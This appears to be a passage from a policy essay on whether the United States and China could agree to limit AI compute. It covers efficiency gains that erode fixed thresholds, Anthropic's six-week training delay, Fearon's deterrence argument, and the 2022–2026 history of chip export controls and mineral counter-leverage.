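China starts with 20% of the American level of compute. Equal supplies of new chips would make China the rising state, so it would gain by delaying a settlement. A freeze would remove that motive for both countries, as far as compute is concerned, but would keep China at 20% for as long as it lasted. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal.

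The ceiling on training runs doesn't change either stock. The United States would still pull ahead in the number of models it could run, so it would keep part of its reason to wait.

### Why compute looks like the right thing to limit

Very few countries and companies matter for a limit on compute. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, uses data from August 2026 and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute behind notable frontier models. A deal between their governments would therefore cover almost all of this compute at first. Scher and colleagues think another country would probably catch up within a couple of years unless the deal also bound other countries.

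Production is even more concentrated. MUFG puts the American company Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at over 80%. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, an advocacy paper, adds that the machinery and factories belong mostly to firms in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that electricity for data centres was the most common bottleneck in 2024 and 2025, but that the bottleneck is shifting to chip manufacturing in 2026. A cap on chip output would therefore take effect almost at once.

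*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how, for at least a decade, developers have used growing amounts of data and computing power to build steadily better models.

China's progress seems to count against this. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That lead is short given that the United States has five times China's compute.

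America's short lead over China may be about what we should expect from its advantage in chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. If training runs also grow as fast as the world's stock of chips, the combined gain is roughly tenfold a year. A fivefold advantage in chips would then give a lead of about eight months. This calculation is rough, because the largest company in each country matters more than the national total, and Chinese developers also learn from American models. Still, when progress is this fast, a short lead doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

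### What a fixed limit permits later

The same improvement in methods is the main objection to a compute limit. The estimate of a threefold gain each year comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). If it continued, a treaty that never changed its thresholds would permit more and more:

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run needed with the starting methods to match a legal run of 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
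| Ceiling that would hold capability constant | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| H100s needed for 90 days to match the best legal run at the start | 130 | 43 | 14 |

Two 2025 models, China's DeepSeek-R1 and America's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the treaty started in 2025, a legal training run would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months and gpt-oss-120B after about 18. After two years, 14 chips could do what took 130 at the start, and the treaty would let anyone keep more than 14 unmonitored. After a little more than four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would have to report, could produce a model as capable as the treaty's upper threshold allowed at the start.

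Methods may also improve in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Governments could lower a threshold on schedule if methods improved steadily, but they would have little warning of another jump like that.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a finished model. It can fall without any gain in training efficiency, such as when chips get cheaper, suppliers cut their margins, or a small model learns to do what a large one did. Using 13 instead of 3 in the table would therefore overstate the gain after two years as 169-fold rather than ninefold. The running cost matters more for a ceiling on total capacity. It falls partly because models do the same work with less computation,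 so a country at its ceiling could get more work out of the same chips.

Scher and colleagues would respond by banning the research. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, informants and intelligence. They acknowledge that the ban would be an extraordinary restriction on science. It would also get harder to enforce as AI models took over more of the research. Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, would instead make all AI research public, so that governments can see what is happening and companies in several countries can catch up.

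Publication has an advantage in a bargain over relative power because it can give both countries the same better methods at the same time. Each then becomes more capable but neither gains on the other, so neither has a new reason to wait. Only a secret advance shifts the balance. But published methods also help states outside the agreement, and publication does not stop the hidden 14-chip cluster. A ban on research therefore suits governments that fear superintelligence itself, while publication suits those that mainly fear each other.

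### Chinese chips

A limit that depends on American control of supply will weaken if China can make its own chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance. But this happened largely because official Nvidia exports had paused, so it is weaker evidence about Huawei's output than it seems.

That output is small. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power would still be only 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because its manufacturer can't get the machines for more advanced chips and Nvidia's output is growing faster. But Europe 2031 assumes China's share of the world total will rise from 11% to around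 15% by 2031, and CNAS (2025) warns Chinese investment could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control.

The best time for the United States to negotiate a limit depends on which forecast is right. If China's share keeps falling, the United States is the rising state and gains by waiting. If China's share climbs, American control of supply will weaken, and Washington would get better terms for a limit now than in 2031. The summary of Plan A assumes that about ten years would pass before anyone could build up computing power that others can't track.

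Chinese chip factories are a smaller problem for a limit that China has signed, because a joint cap would apply to Huawei as well as Nvidia. China's progress in chipmaking would then mostly determine how much it could ask for in return for agreeing to the cap.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation gives a country another way around a shortage of compute. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The second model can then do much of what the first can, without repeating the first model's long and expensive training.

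Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, see this as an argument for slowing American companies even without a treaty. Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to distil from and less worth stealing. The argument works only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American models.

Distillation makes a lead less valuable, so a state would accept less in return for giving it up. In the earlier two-period example, the rising state gained 0.5 by racing. If distillation let its rival win back 0.2 of that, the rising state would gain only 0.3 by racing and would accept a limit for a smaller payment.

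A ceiling on training runs is less strict than it looks, because countries would still have models trained above the ceiling before the treaty, and a developer could use those models' answers as training data for a legal run. Negotiators would have to decide whether the computation behind those answers counts. Larsen and Dean's accounts offer one way to do this, since they identify which part of the compute spent on serving customers produces results that go back into training.

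### What a six-week delay can show

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay applies to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, and lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision.

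A six-week delay is between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead as Amodei describes it, but it probably sets capabilities back by far less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model's figure is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start in January with better methods than it had in November.

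Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, the group expects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. Larsen and Dean think their 15% cap on research compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. All these numbers come from closely related forecasts by one group, and nobody can yet check them against events. But they suggest that negotiators who want to limit future power should focus more on how much compute goes into the research before a training run than on when the run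 starts.

Anthropic's delay can still show governments how many staff and customers a company loses by holding back. Outside evaluators to whom Anthropic has given roughly the same access as employees could also learn how to confirm that a company has really delayed a training run, which inspectors would need to do under a treaty.

Anthropic's pause provides very little evidence about whether two rival states would keep an agreement. China promised nothing in return, other American companies kept training, and Anthropic can resume whenever it likes. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a pause by the whole United States might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A concession that delays progress by 2 or 3 days is also weak evidence that anyone would give up more, since a company with no intention of losing its lead could still make it.

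Amodei doesn't present the delay as a step towards a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, though he does want the United States to coordinate with China on safety. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. That would be a much more informative signal because it would give up a real part of the US lead, but it would also be riskier for the same reason if China didn't respond.

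### From capability to bargaining power

A compute limit might hold down AI capability without much changing what states can demand of each other. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach human-level AI will begin a hundred-year dynasty. Fearon's 2025 essay, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is the most thorough argument against this belief.

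Fearon accepts that AI will make armies more effective, but argues that it won't free a country from the fear of nuclear retaliation, and that this fear limits how far nuclear powers can coerce each other. To escape this fear, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them realistically. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% reliable, the whole plan would have only a 37% chance of working. Better AI could make each step more reliable, but Fearon doubts that it could give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the whole plan's chance of success. The other side could also add decoys, disconnect its command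 systems from outside networks, or keep missile submarines in a large lake where no enemy could hunt them.

Perfect defence would also be hard to achieve, because missiles can change course unpredictably and a country can deliver a bomb without one. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A country that feared for its deterrent could also smuggle small weapons into its rival's territory in advance. These countermeasures are alarming, and Fearon grants that a race to restore deterrence would also be dangerous.

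His argument is weaker for disputes that neither side would risk nuclear war over. He accepts that AI could help a country seize marginal territory, or help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) emphasized this exception in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, six months before Fearon's essay appeared. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to use them there would not have been believable. By the same reasoning, they think a United States that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but would struggle to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and that the winner might start such conflicts freely.

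The two positions are closer than they look, as the two-period example shows. Suppose that 0.8 of everything two countries care about is their own territory and political survival, which nuclear weapons protect whatever happens in AI. The remaining 0.2 is regional influence, and the rising state's share of it would climb from 30% to 80%. Its total gain from waiting is then only 0.1, compared with 0.5 if AI decided everything. If it also lost 0.1 by racing, it would accept a limit without compensation. But in a negotiation about regional influence alone, its share would still climb from 30% to 80%, so it would have as much reason as before to delay a settlement. Fearon's argument therefore implies that a general limit on compute would require less compensation, but it is much less help in settling a dispute over the South China Sea.

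Replies to Fearon also concern what leaders believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which cites his essay, answers that even unfounded fears of a first strike might make governments quick to attack in a crisis. AI capability is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might overrate its chances. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he too sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears that the other is about to strike. Even if he is right about the weapons, a compute limit could help by giving both governments an agreed number to look at.

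A larger gap in the argument is that nuclear weapons would do little to protect the declining state from economic pressure. Fearon expects a nuclear state to answer coercion over vital interests by threatening to run nuclear risks, but it could hardly make that threat over the loss of a market or a supplier. A country that led the world in AI might gain the kind of economic leverage that, in Fearon's 1995 account, the United States feared Iraq would get from Kuwait's oil.

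Fearon expects the worst effects of AI to come from individuals and small groups, who might use it to make biological weapons or to spread distrust on a large scale. The United States and China could both want to stop them from making biological weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither side would need to compensate the other for accepting such a limit, since neither would be giving up power to the other. But the limit would have to remain strict as methods improved, because a terrorist needs only one sufficiently capable model, whether or not larger ones exist.

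## How the United States and China have bargained over chips

The United States and China have not agreed on any of these limits, but the United States has unilaterally restricted China's supply of chips since October 2022. China has responded mainly by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. Each government has since eased some of its restrictions, sometimes for money and sometimes for a concession from the other.

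### From licences to a share of the revenue

The Biden administration's first controls required a licence to export certain advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has tightened them several times since. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the controls aim to limit the compute that Chinese companies can use to build and run frontier models for both military and civilian purposes.

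The United States tightened its chip export controls again in December 2024 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). China retaliated that month by banning exports of some critical minerals to the United States, as The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports. The minerals include gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in products from chips to military equipment.

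In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security went further with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also covered the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the scheme.

By then the administration had tightened one control itself. In April 2025 it began to require a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier rules. In July it reversed course, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had made the H20 part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia on 31 July to question it about the chip's security, and they later discouraged Chinese firms from buying it.

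The United States next offered the H200, which has more than six times the H20's rated speed and is one generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's current line. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). He called the payment a tariff.

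At $30,000 a chip, the US government's share of the revenue from a million H200s would be $7.5 billion, less than 2% of what five large technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025. That is poor compensation if a million chips would noticeably strengthen China. The revenue share makes more sense if American officials thought the sales would do little harm or would bring some other benefit.

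### A ratio that only one side wrote

BIS put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application for chips up to roughly the H200's level on its merits, where previously they presumed that they would refuse. Applicants have to meet several conditions:

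- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.
- The seller must list remote users in China and several other countries, and the buyer must screen its customers.

According to the rule, these conditions are meant to stop China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's, so BIS was explicitly regulating relative power.

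The 50% cap resembles the tonnage ratios of 1922, but it is a condition of sale that the United States can change without asking China. It also counts only American purchases of the same chip. If American customers bought 100 H200s and 200 newer chips that are twice as fast, they would add the equivalent of 500 H200s, while China could buy only 50, or 10% as much. If China started with 20% of America's compute and added nothing else, its compute would fall below 20% of America's even if it bought everything the cap allowed. The cap would stop rising once Americans stopped buying H200s.

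### Minerals as counter-leverage

China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite. Its export controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war of 2025. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea that October, China suspended its ban on mineral exports until 27 November 2026.

American imports of the rare earths that China restricted separately in April 2025 have been slow to recover. Imports of the restricted compounds and metals averaged 76.8 tonnes a month before April 2025 and 19.3 tonnes a month between November 2025 and September 2026, according to figures from the think tank CSIS cited in IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026). Some buyers may have found other suppliers, but American officials also complained in September 2026 that China was delivering less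 than it had promised.

China's ability to cut off mineral supplies gives the United States a reason not to tighten its chip controls too far. Suppose the United States would gain 0.05 from a new control but lose 0.15 if China cut off the minerals. It should add the control only if it thinks the chance of a cutoff is less than one in three. China's leverage will weaken as other countries open mines and refineries.

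### Three summits and a new rule

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington on 24 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Washington they extended the truce by only two months, as *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports, and left technology restrictions for later talks.

Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since described plans for the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and to warn each other about serious incidents. This could make a crisis less likely, but neither government would have to give up any compute.

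On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, BIS filed a rule on chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so the threshold is around 750 H100s. In about 16 days, that many chips could complete the largest training run that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow.

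Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sold there might end up in China.

The rule could have a large effect if the United States enforces it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that Chinese companies would rent nearly a third of their advanced compute from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and that smuggled chips would supply another 7%. Without either source, they would have about 60% of the forecast amount.

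The American government was also divided over the rule. Lutnick's department issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said this had never happened before. Lutnick had wanted softer limits than Secretary of State Marco Rubio and much of the National Security Council's staff did. Supporters of the tougher policy feared that Trump might trade the rule away in Shenzhen.

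He did not announce any such trade, and the rule took effect on the day of the summit. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) noted that their dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

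China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. On 24 November, it extended the suspension of its mineral ban, which it could have let expire in retaliation. The Straits Times reports that the extension runs until 10 January 2027, when the rest of the truce also expires, so China gave up this form of retaliation for only about six weeks. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing had kept a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure went further.

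Xi wants stable relations while he prepares for a leadership congress in 2027, so China's restraint may also have had little to do with chips.

### Congress takes the decision away from the president

In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban Blackwell sales, added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing objected that this and two related measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

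Nvidia had lobbied successfully against a similar measure the year before, with White House support. Resistance was weaker this time. The Republicans had lost the midterm elections, and there were reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. Both strengthened calls in Washington for tougher measures. (Huang has testified that he did not believe she was a spy and gave her no confidential information.)

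On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three export-control measures in the final bill. Faisal (2026) describes the measures in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The AI Overwatch Act would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December.

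A statutory ban would make it harder for a president to offer Blackwell chips to China at a summit. China would have more reason to believe American threats to withhold chips, but also more reason to doubt American promises to sell them. Congress would have to approve any later exchange of chips for minerals or for a mutual limit on compute.

### What the two governments have traded

| Date | Step | Kind of move |
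|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US requires licences for advanced chips | Unilateral denial |
| December 2024 | US widens its controls, and China bans mineral exports to the US | Unilateral denial by each |
| July and August 2025 | US allows H20 sales and takes 15% of the revenue | Exchange for magnets, by Lutnick's account, and sale for money |
| October and November 2025 | Truce brings tariff relief and suspends the mineral ban | Exchange of assets |
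| December 2025 and January 2026 | US allows H200 sales and takes 25% of the proceeds | Sale for money, with a one-sided cap |
| By November 2026 | China restricts imports of the H200 | Unilateral refusal |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Exchange of information |
| 16 November 2026 | US restricts overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Unilateral denial |
| 24 November 2026 | China extends its mineral pause | Short-term restraint under the truce |
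| December 2026 | AI Overwatch Act, not yet law | Unilateral denial |

Neither government has promised to limit its own stock of chips, its total computing capacity or the size of its training runs, so none of these steps is a mutual limit on compute. The three-way meeting with President Putin in Shenzhen produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

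The record shows that governments will bargain over assets that give a state power. The clearest case is the H20 chip, where, if Lutnick's account is right, the United States gave China some compute in return for minerals that American industries needed. The truce is weaker evidence, because it also covered tariffs and farm goods, and it isn't clear how much of China's concession on minerals was made in exchange for chips.

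These bargains differ from those in Chadefaux's model, where the rising state gives up some of its own future power. The United States, the rising state in compute, is reducing its rival's power, which makes the shift larger. In the illustrative projection used earlier, China's compute falls from 20% of America's to 9% in two years. If that 9% included rented and smuggled compute in the proportions that the Institute for Progress forecast, losing both would lower it to about 5%. American controls therefore increase what the United States can gain by waiting.

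### Why China turned down chips it could have had

Nvidia said in mid-November 2026 that it had stopped shipping H200s to China amid Beijing's import restrictions, according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). If compute is a source of power, it seems odd for China to restrict chip imports when it has less compute than the United States.

The most common explanation for why China would refuse the chips is that it wants to be self-sufficient. If Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, Huawei loses customers and experience, and China depends more on a supplier whose government changed its mind about the H20 within three months. Suppose buying the chips would raise China's share of power by 0.05 this period, but the resulting weakness in its own chip industry would lower that share by 0.01 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later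 losses are worth 0.09 today, which is more than the gain, so China should refuse. With a discount factor of 0.7, they are worth only about 0.02, and it should buy.

China still wants some American compute while it pursues self-sufficiency. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter, and China's Commerce Ministry objected when the United States restricted overseas data centres. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks Beijing was also pleased when Trump helped Huang return to his job after a brief resignation, because it showed that the president still believed in selling technology to China. China's behaviour is consistent with a policy of protecting Huawei by keeping Nvidia's better chips out of Chinese data centres, where they would displace Huawei's, while letting companies rent the same chips abroad.

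The weakness of this explanation is that Huawei can't fill the gap soon. The Council on Foreign Relations expected it to fall further behind Nvidia through 2027. For the explanation to hold, China would have to be very patient or believe it could get enough compute in other ways.

China might instead be holding out for better chips. It turned away from the H20, and the next American offer was the much faster H200, so refusing may have seemed to work. But Trump made that offer after a summit that covered many other issues, and there is no sign that China's refusal caused it. China also restricted the H200, which we would expect it to accept more readily than the H20 if it only wanted better terms. An offer of Blackwell chips would be a good test, because China would lift its import restrictions if it were holding out for quality but would probably keep them if it were protecting Huawei.

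Security may also matter. Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20, and chips with American location tracking would worry them more. The conditions on H200 sales also give the United States information about who uses the chips, and Coe and Vaynman found that this kind of exposure makes states refuse inspection. Security concerns would better explain a ban on American chips in government and military systems than a broad restriction on commercial buyers.

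Another possibility is that Chinese leaders value additional compute less than Americans think they should. Chan's account of Chinese policy, which emphasises using AI throughout the economy, gives this some support. But if Chinese leaders saw little value in more compute, they would have had less reason to protest about the overseas data centres. A desire for self-sufficiency combined with distrust of the supplier fits the evidence best, though the other motives may have played a part too.

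### Selling a chip after it is out of date

In Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China "in two years or three years", because the company would have something better by then. His decision to allow H200 sales followed similar reasoning, since Nvidia already had a faster chip.

The effect of such a delay on relative power depends mostly on how many chips China can buy. Suppose the best chip doubles in speed every two years and China may buy each model two years late. The best chip China can buy is then always half as fast as America's. If both countries buy the same number each year, China adds half as much compute as the United States. If China started with 20% as much compute as the United States, that ratio would rise.

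Suppose instead that China's whole stock of chips is two years behind America's in both quantity and quality. If both stocks grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, China has about 9% of America's compute. With a three-year delay, it has about 3%. These percentages stay the same as long as the delay and the growth rate do, so neither country would gain relative compute by waiting.

A steady delay could therefore act somewhat like a limit on relative power, even though both countries' chip stocks kept growing. But only the United States would control the delay. An American president could shorten it in exchange for money or lengthen it during a dispute, whereas a treaty binds both parties, at least on paper. China would have no reason to accept the resulting balance as permanent, and this would give it a strong incentive to build its own chips.

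Trump's remark is a particularly weak promise. His term ends in January 2029, a little over two years after he spoke, so his successor could be the one to decide. The AI Overwatch Act wouldn't necessarily conflict with the promise, because an 18-month ban starting in December 2026 would end in mid-2028, before the earliest date he mentioned.

The delay also matters more if AI is about to change quickly. Two years is at least twice as long as the American lead in models that Amodei describes. If AI starts to automate AI research during those two years, China could receive Blackwell chips only after the largest shift in power. If progress is gradual and nuclear weapons keep both countries safe, as Fearon expects, the delay would mainly mean somewhat slower economic growth for China.

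Delaying chip sales does much less to address worries about what AI can do in anyone's hands. An older chip remains just as dangerous after a faster one comes out, and better methods let it do more each year. A policy of selling superseded chips might preserve an American lead while still giving China every capability a few years later.

### The cases for denial and for sale

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures in the defence bill, summarised them as "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China". She also wants every exported chip tagged so the government can tell which country it goes to. Scott, a Republican, opened the 3 December hearing on export controls by saying the committee was meeting because "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

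Supporters of denial see smuggling and remote access as reasons to close gaps in the controls. Huang accepted at the hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Tracking chips would help against smuggling, and it could later help inspectors count chips under a treaty. But a system that the United States designed to enforce its own controls would need changes before China trusted it for treaty inspections.

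Those who favor selling the chips start from the same goal. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says that America must win the global AI competition and is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He adds that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Bessent has described the administration's broader economic aim as "to de-risk, not to decouple".

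The two sides disagree partly about whether selling chips keeps China dependent or helps it catch up. A Chinese customer that relies on Nvidia has less reason to support a domestic rival, and the United States can threaten to cut off that customer's supply. But after a cutoff, China would still have the chips it had already bought and could use them to train models that compete with American ones.

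China's import restrictions currently weaken the case for selling it chips, because a country can't become dependent on chips it won't buy. They also weaken a common objection to denying China chips, which is that denial pushes it to develop its own. Beijing kept protecting its industry even when the United States offered to sell. Earlier controls may still have pushed China to develop its own chips, because it had been under them for almost three years by the time of those offers and might have welcomed the same chips in 2022.

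Both sides of the American debate want the United States to stay ahead. Neither has offered to limit American compute, and China hasn't offered to limit its own. A Chinese government that accepted Warren's policy or Huang's would still face a rival that expected to be stronger next year.
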